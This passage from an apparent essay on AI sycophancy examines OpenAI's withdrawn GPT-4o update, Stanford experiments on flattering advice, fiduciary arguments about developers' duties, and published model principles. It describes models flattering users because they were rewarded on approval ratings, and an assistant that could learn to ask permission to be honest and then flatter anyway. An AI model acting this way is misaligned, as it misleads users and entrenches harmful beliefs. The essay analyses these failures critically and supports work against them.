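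The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in a live trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the old version.

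In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In a longer account, it added that interpreting users' feedback correctly was its own responsibility. An investment adviser has the same responsibility when a client is excited about penny stocks.

This is OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake, written within a week. The thumbs ratings probably made things worse, but OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed. There is better evidence that the live trial failed, in that users' approval counted in favour of a model that OpenAI decided within days was bad for them.

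### What flattering advice does to people

Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford published experiments on flattering advice in *Science* in 2026. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model that either affirmed what they had done or didn't. According to Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, participants found the sycophantic responses more trustworthy and were more likely to say they would return with similar questions. But Cheng and colleagues also found that people who received these responses were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

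Some participants were in the right, and the model had only one side of the story. But participants were assigned to models at random, so each group should have had about the same number of people who were in the right. The affirming model made people surer of themselves whether or not they had reason to be.

The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. The comparison also leaves some doubt about whether flattery made people more stubborn or frank replies made them more conciliatory. Either way, a developer who chose between the two models by users' ratings would release the one that left users less willing to make up.

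This result is more worrying than that of the earlier experiment with reading recommendations, where a survey could identify which article people thought had done them more good. With flattering advice, users' trust is part of the problem, so asking them whether they trust the assistant misleads the developer.

### What a developer owes its users

Lange argues that developers owe fiduciary duties to the users of some assistants. The company behind an assistant controls its training, personality and memory. Users can't inspect what the company does or protect themselves from it, and they come to rely on the assistant as they tell it more about their lives.

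A fiduciary must have power over another person's interests and have undertaken to act for that person. Power alone isn't enough, since employers have it too. In Lange's view, a developer gives this undertaking through the assistant's design. An assistant that seems attentive to the user and concerned for her interests invites her to rely on it, and the law can hold a fiduciary to such an undertaking even if a contract disclaims it.

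This is the most debatable step, because a good salesman is also attentive, yet few customers think he has promised to put them first. Lange replies that the undertaking is stronger when an assistant is built for advice or companionship, when it invites users to confide in it, and when they use it for a long time. A general-purpose assistant that Ruth has configured and confided in for months would qualify. The reply is convincing for personal advice but less convincing for everyday use of the same assistant to tidy spreadsheets.

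Lange leaves social media platforms aside, partly because of objections like Khan and Pozen's. Lange's argument is about what developers ought to do, and courts have not adopted it.

A developer under these duties would owe its users four things. Loyalty and care are familiar from human fiduciaries, though Lange puts particular emphasis on the duty to investigate. A user's beliefs may drift away from reality over months in which each conversation looks harmless. She is unlikely to notice, but the company could see the pattern across many users. A developer that could detect such harm and doesn't look has breached its duty of care, even if it could have done nothing about it. (Watching users this closely also gives the company more power over them, as Lange acknowledges.)

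Candour means telling users what they need to know to protect themselves, both at the start and when something important changes. Lange cites a study of an AI companion that its developer altered without telling users, after which posts about mental health in the users' online community rose roughly fivefold. A sign-up warning about sycophancy isn't enough, because people forget it or assume the current conversation is an exception. Ruth may know that assistants flatter and still believe what hers says about her letter, so the assistant has to be candid about the letter.

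The remaining duty, good faith, limits what a developer may use its control for. It matters most when the developer changes an assistant for users' own good.

### When does a metric create a conflict of interest?

Lange's account of loyalty turns on what a developer measures when it trains and tests a model.

| What the developer measures | Example | What follows for its duties |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the user | Whether Ruth's letter achieved what she wanted | Loyalty requires the developer to pursue it |
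| Satisfaction | Whether she gave the reply a thumbs-up | Relying on a poor measure is first of all a failure of care |
| Retention or revenue | Whether she came back or renewed her subscription | The developer has a conflict of interest |

A satisfaction score can mislead a developer, but the developer gains nothing from the error itself and would prefer an accurate score if it only wanted to help. But it profits from retention whether or not Ruth benefits. When retention conflicts with her interests, a developer that trains on it is using its control over her assistant to pursue its own interest.

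On Lange's account, that is a breach even if no user is harmed, just as the solicitor in *Boardman v Phipps* was liable although the trust had gained. The rule is this strict because nobody can rely on a judgment made under a conflict of interest, even if the judgment was sound. A company may still make money, but it must not put its interest in engagement ahead of the user's interests.

Using a satisfaction score also becomes a matter of loyalty if the developer knows that the score rewards flattery and keeps it because a better one would reduce engagement. The boundary is less clear than the table suggests. A company might use thumbs-up ratings because they predict renewals, in which case it is pursuing retention. An auditor would need to know why the company chose the measure as well as what it measured.

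By this test, the GPT-4o update looks more like carelessness than disloyalty. OpenAI misread a satisfaction score, and it withdrew the model even though trial users had liked it. But its live trials also track usage patterns, and the company didn't explain how much those patterns influenced its decision to release the update. If OpenAI preferred the new version partly because people used it more, the conflict of interest was also present.

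Fiduciary law offers a sequence of remedies for conflicts of interest, and a developer that can eliminate a conflict must do so. That would mean no longer earning more when users stay longer. A flat monthly fee partly does this, since extra hours of conversation cost the company money, but the company still earns more if Ruth renews.

If the developer can't eliminate the conflict, it must neutralise it, so that the commercial interest doesn't affect its judgment. Lange suggests separating the staff who are responsible for engagement figures from those who design the model's behaviour, having independent reviewers examine the training, recording the reasons for decisions, and making identifiable people accountable for those decisions.

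If neither remedy works, the developer must stop the conflicted activity, which presumably means training on retention, not running the assistant. Lange thinks developers may well reach this stage, because neutralising a conflict is harder for them than for a financial adviser. An adviser's commission is at least separate from her advice, while the engagement figure may be part of what the model is trained to maximise. This is a difference of degree, since commissions do influence advisers. But an adviser can notice the temptation and resist it, whereas the company's own engineers may struggle to find a similar bias once training has built it into a model's behaviour.

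### Changing an assistant for the user's own good

Lange imagines a developer that decides its users would be better off with an assistant that resists them more. The developer expects engagement to fall but makes the change anyway, after announcing it and explaining why. Some users have spent months setting up the assistant to work differently, and the update overrides their settings.

The developer hasn't acted for profit, neglected a known harm or hidden anything. Lange still thinks it has breached its duty of good faith, because users signed up for an assistant, not the company's view of how they should live. Lange compares the developer to a trustee who manages a fund competently but according to her own ideology. This resembles the position of the union's trustees in *Cowan v Scargill*.

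Developers therefore need a stronger justification for a change that rests mainly on their own view of users' welfare. They should document that reason, submit it to internal review, and consider a setting that lets users choose. Changes that the law requires, or that prevent abuse or protect children and third parties, don't need this extra justification, provided that is the real reason for them. Developers should still tell users about these changes.

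This rule would have allowed OpenAI to withdraw its update. The flattering version had been fully available for only a few days, so not many people had come to depend on it, and it broke principles that OpenAI had already published. If it had been in use for a year, some users would have had a serious complaint about losing it.

The rule also protects an assistant's original design. Lange gives developers wide latitude in that design, so a company may launch a blunt assistant but needs special reasons to make a gentle one blunter. That seems fair to someone who chose the gentle one. It would be perverse if the rule also protected flattery, but the duty of candour gives developers a reason to remove it. A developer that does so is correcting its own failure to be honest with users, and doesn't have to justify the change with a theory of what is good for them. It can let Ruth choose the tone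 and still require the assistant to mention the accusation of bribery.

### Risky but lawful requests

Omar asks his assistant which vape is best for a beginner. He is an adult and vaping is legal, but it is probably bad for his health. Erickson (2026) discusses this request in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* as a test of "fiduciary design". Under this approach, conversational agents built to seem like advisers should meet an adviser's standards of loyalty, care and privacy.

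Erickson would let the assistant answer. It could warn Omar about the risks, as a trusted adviser would, but it wouldn't act as a moral authority. It could help someone who wants to gamble, and suggest a helpline if he showed clear signs of a gambling problem. It would refuse to give advice on self-harm or help with illegal or highly unethical acts. For cases in between, Erickson suggests considering how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is immediate or builds up slowly, and whether it affects anyone besides the user.

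These are sensible considerations, but Erickson doesn't rank them and leaves the hard cases to judgment in context. Vaping does slow and possibly severe harm, mostly to the person who vapes. A ban on slow, severe harm would rule out helping Omar, while a rule that adults may harm themselves would permit almost anything. A soft paternalist would make sure Omar knew the risks and then help him, and Erickson reaches roughly the same conclusion.

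Erickson would let assistants pursue engagement as long as they put the user's interests first, and would have them disclose conflicts of interest. An assistant whose owner takes money from payday lenders would have to say so before advising a user on a small-business loan. Lange would ask for more, because disclosure doesn't remove the conflict.

The two accounts also differ on user distress. Erickson wants the assistant to adjust its behaviour when a user shows signs of distress. Lange would want to know who decided which signs count, on what evidence, and whether anyone outside the company had checked. An assistant could meet both demands, but Lange's would be harder to meet with a well-written reply.

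### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published principles for their assistants that bear on the conflict between what a user wants now and what she would endorse later. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under these values, models should serve what people value, and instructions are usually the clearest signal of that.

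OpenAI doesn't want its models to follow instructions blindly. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes passages in which OpenAI warns against a model that aims at immediate approval, and equally against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that she might regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what she will eventually think as "a decision the user has already made".

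This is close to Railton's fully informed self, except that the model may use its idea of what a better-informed Ruth would want only as a reason to inform the actual Ruth, not to overrule her. The Spec also addresses flattery. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but it should not assume they want this based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

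Anthropic addresses users' long-term good more explicitly. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its models, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and well-being, including her long-term flourishing. Claude should not encourage people to depend on it in ways they would not "endorse on reflection". For example, Claude can simply write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming, but doing so may be a disservice to someone who has said she wants to improve her own skills.

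The constitution also warns against paternalism. Claude may object to the way a user wants a bug fixed, but should then try to fix it that way. Claude should also avoid giving needless warnings or lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance.

Both documents would probably lead an assistant to warn Ruth about the accusation in her letter and then help with whatever she decides. They should differ when a user gives no instruction about the thing that might harm her. If Ben confides in an assistant every evening and never mentions his friends, Anthropic wants Claude to support him while showing that it cares whether he has other people to turn to. OpenAI's emphasis on intent gives its model less reason to raise the subject unprompted, although OpenAI also lists care and human agency among its values. Anthropic's approach gives more weight to slow harm and relies more on the model's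 judgment of how the user's life is going.

These statements describe what the companies aim for. OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may fall short of its constitution.

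Evidence about behaviour has to come from tests. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published principles and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. OpenAI uses one of its models to score other models' replies from 1 to 7 against a rubric, after comparing rubric scores with human labels. Anthropic publishes evaluations of Claude's sycophancy. Such tests are useful, but most cover single replies or short conversations, and they can't show whether a user is better off after six months.

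### Can the assistant just ask?

The feed's operator couldn't ask Ruth about each of 1,700 posts, but an assistant can ask her, before it reads the letter, whether she wants criticism or only a spelling check. When a request is ambiguous and she knows the answer, asking is much better than guessing, and it respects her more than acting on any prediction would.

Every question also costs her some time and patience. A rough rule is to ask when

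p × L × r > c

where p is the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, L is how much worse off a wrong guess would leave her, r is the chance that her answer would correct it, and c is the cost of the interruption. Set c at 1. If the assistant is unsure whether she wants criticism, p might be 0.4, L 10 and r 0.9, which gives 3.6, so it should ask. For the choice between two spellings of a word, p might be 0.1 and L 1, which gives 0.09, so it should pick one.

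Asking too often is a fault. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they count unnecessary questions during simple tasks as a failure. Erickson suggests that an agent could ask about privacy preferences at the start of every conversation, but most users would soon dismiss that question as automatically as they dismiss cookie notices.

Asking can also fail because of the user's state of mind when she answers. If Ruth is furious at eleven at night, she may tell the assistant to skip the criticism out of the same impulse that produced the letter. In the formula, r might fall to 0.2, which lowers the total to 0.8, too little to justify asking. The assistant would do better to mention the accusation in one sentence, so that she has the information even if she ignores it, and then do what she asked.

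The wording of the question matters too. Almost everyone asked "Do you want my honest opinion?" will say yes, and some will then give the honest opinion a thumbs-down. A developer that trained on those ratings could teach its assistant to ask for permission to be honest and then flatter the user anyway, or to word its questions so that users state the preferences that are easiest to satisfy. After months of use, the assistant may also have helped form the preferences it asks about.

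Other users can't answer because they don't know. Someone who is slowly losing touch with reality may sincerely say that the assistant is the only one who understands her, so her answer can't replace the monitoring that Lange asks of developers. Asking her also doesn't resolve a conflict of interest if she can't tell how retention targets have affected the advice she gets.

People may also misjudge in advance what they would like, as some participants in the phone-limits experiment seem to have done. An assistant can often give them something to try instead of asking what they would prefer. It could give Ruth two versions of her letter, one with only the spelling corrected and one without the accusation, and let her choose.

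It may be most useful to question Ruth a week after the letter, when the assistant could ask whether she sent it, what happened and whether the advice helped. Many users wouldn't reply, and her answer would still be only a stated preference, but it would reflect consequences she couldn't see when she gave her thumbs-up. A developer could give such answers more weight in training than ratings made on the spot. Some users will still say they preferred the encouragement. If Ruth lost the argument with the council and still wants an assistant that cheers her on, it can adopt the tone she likes, as long as it tells her when she has accused someone of a crime without evidence.
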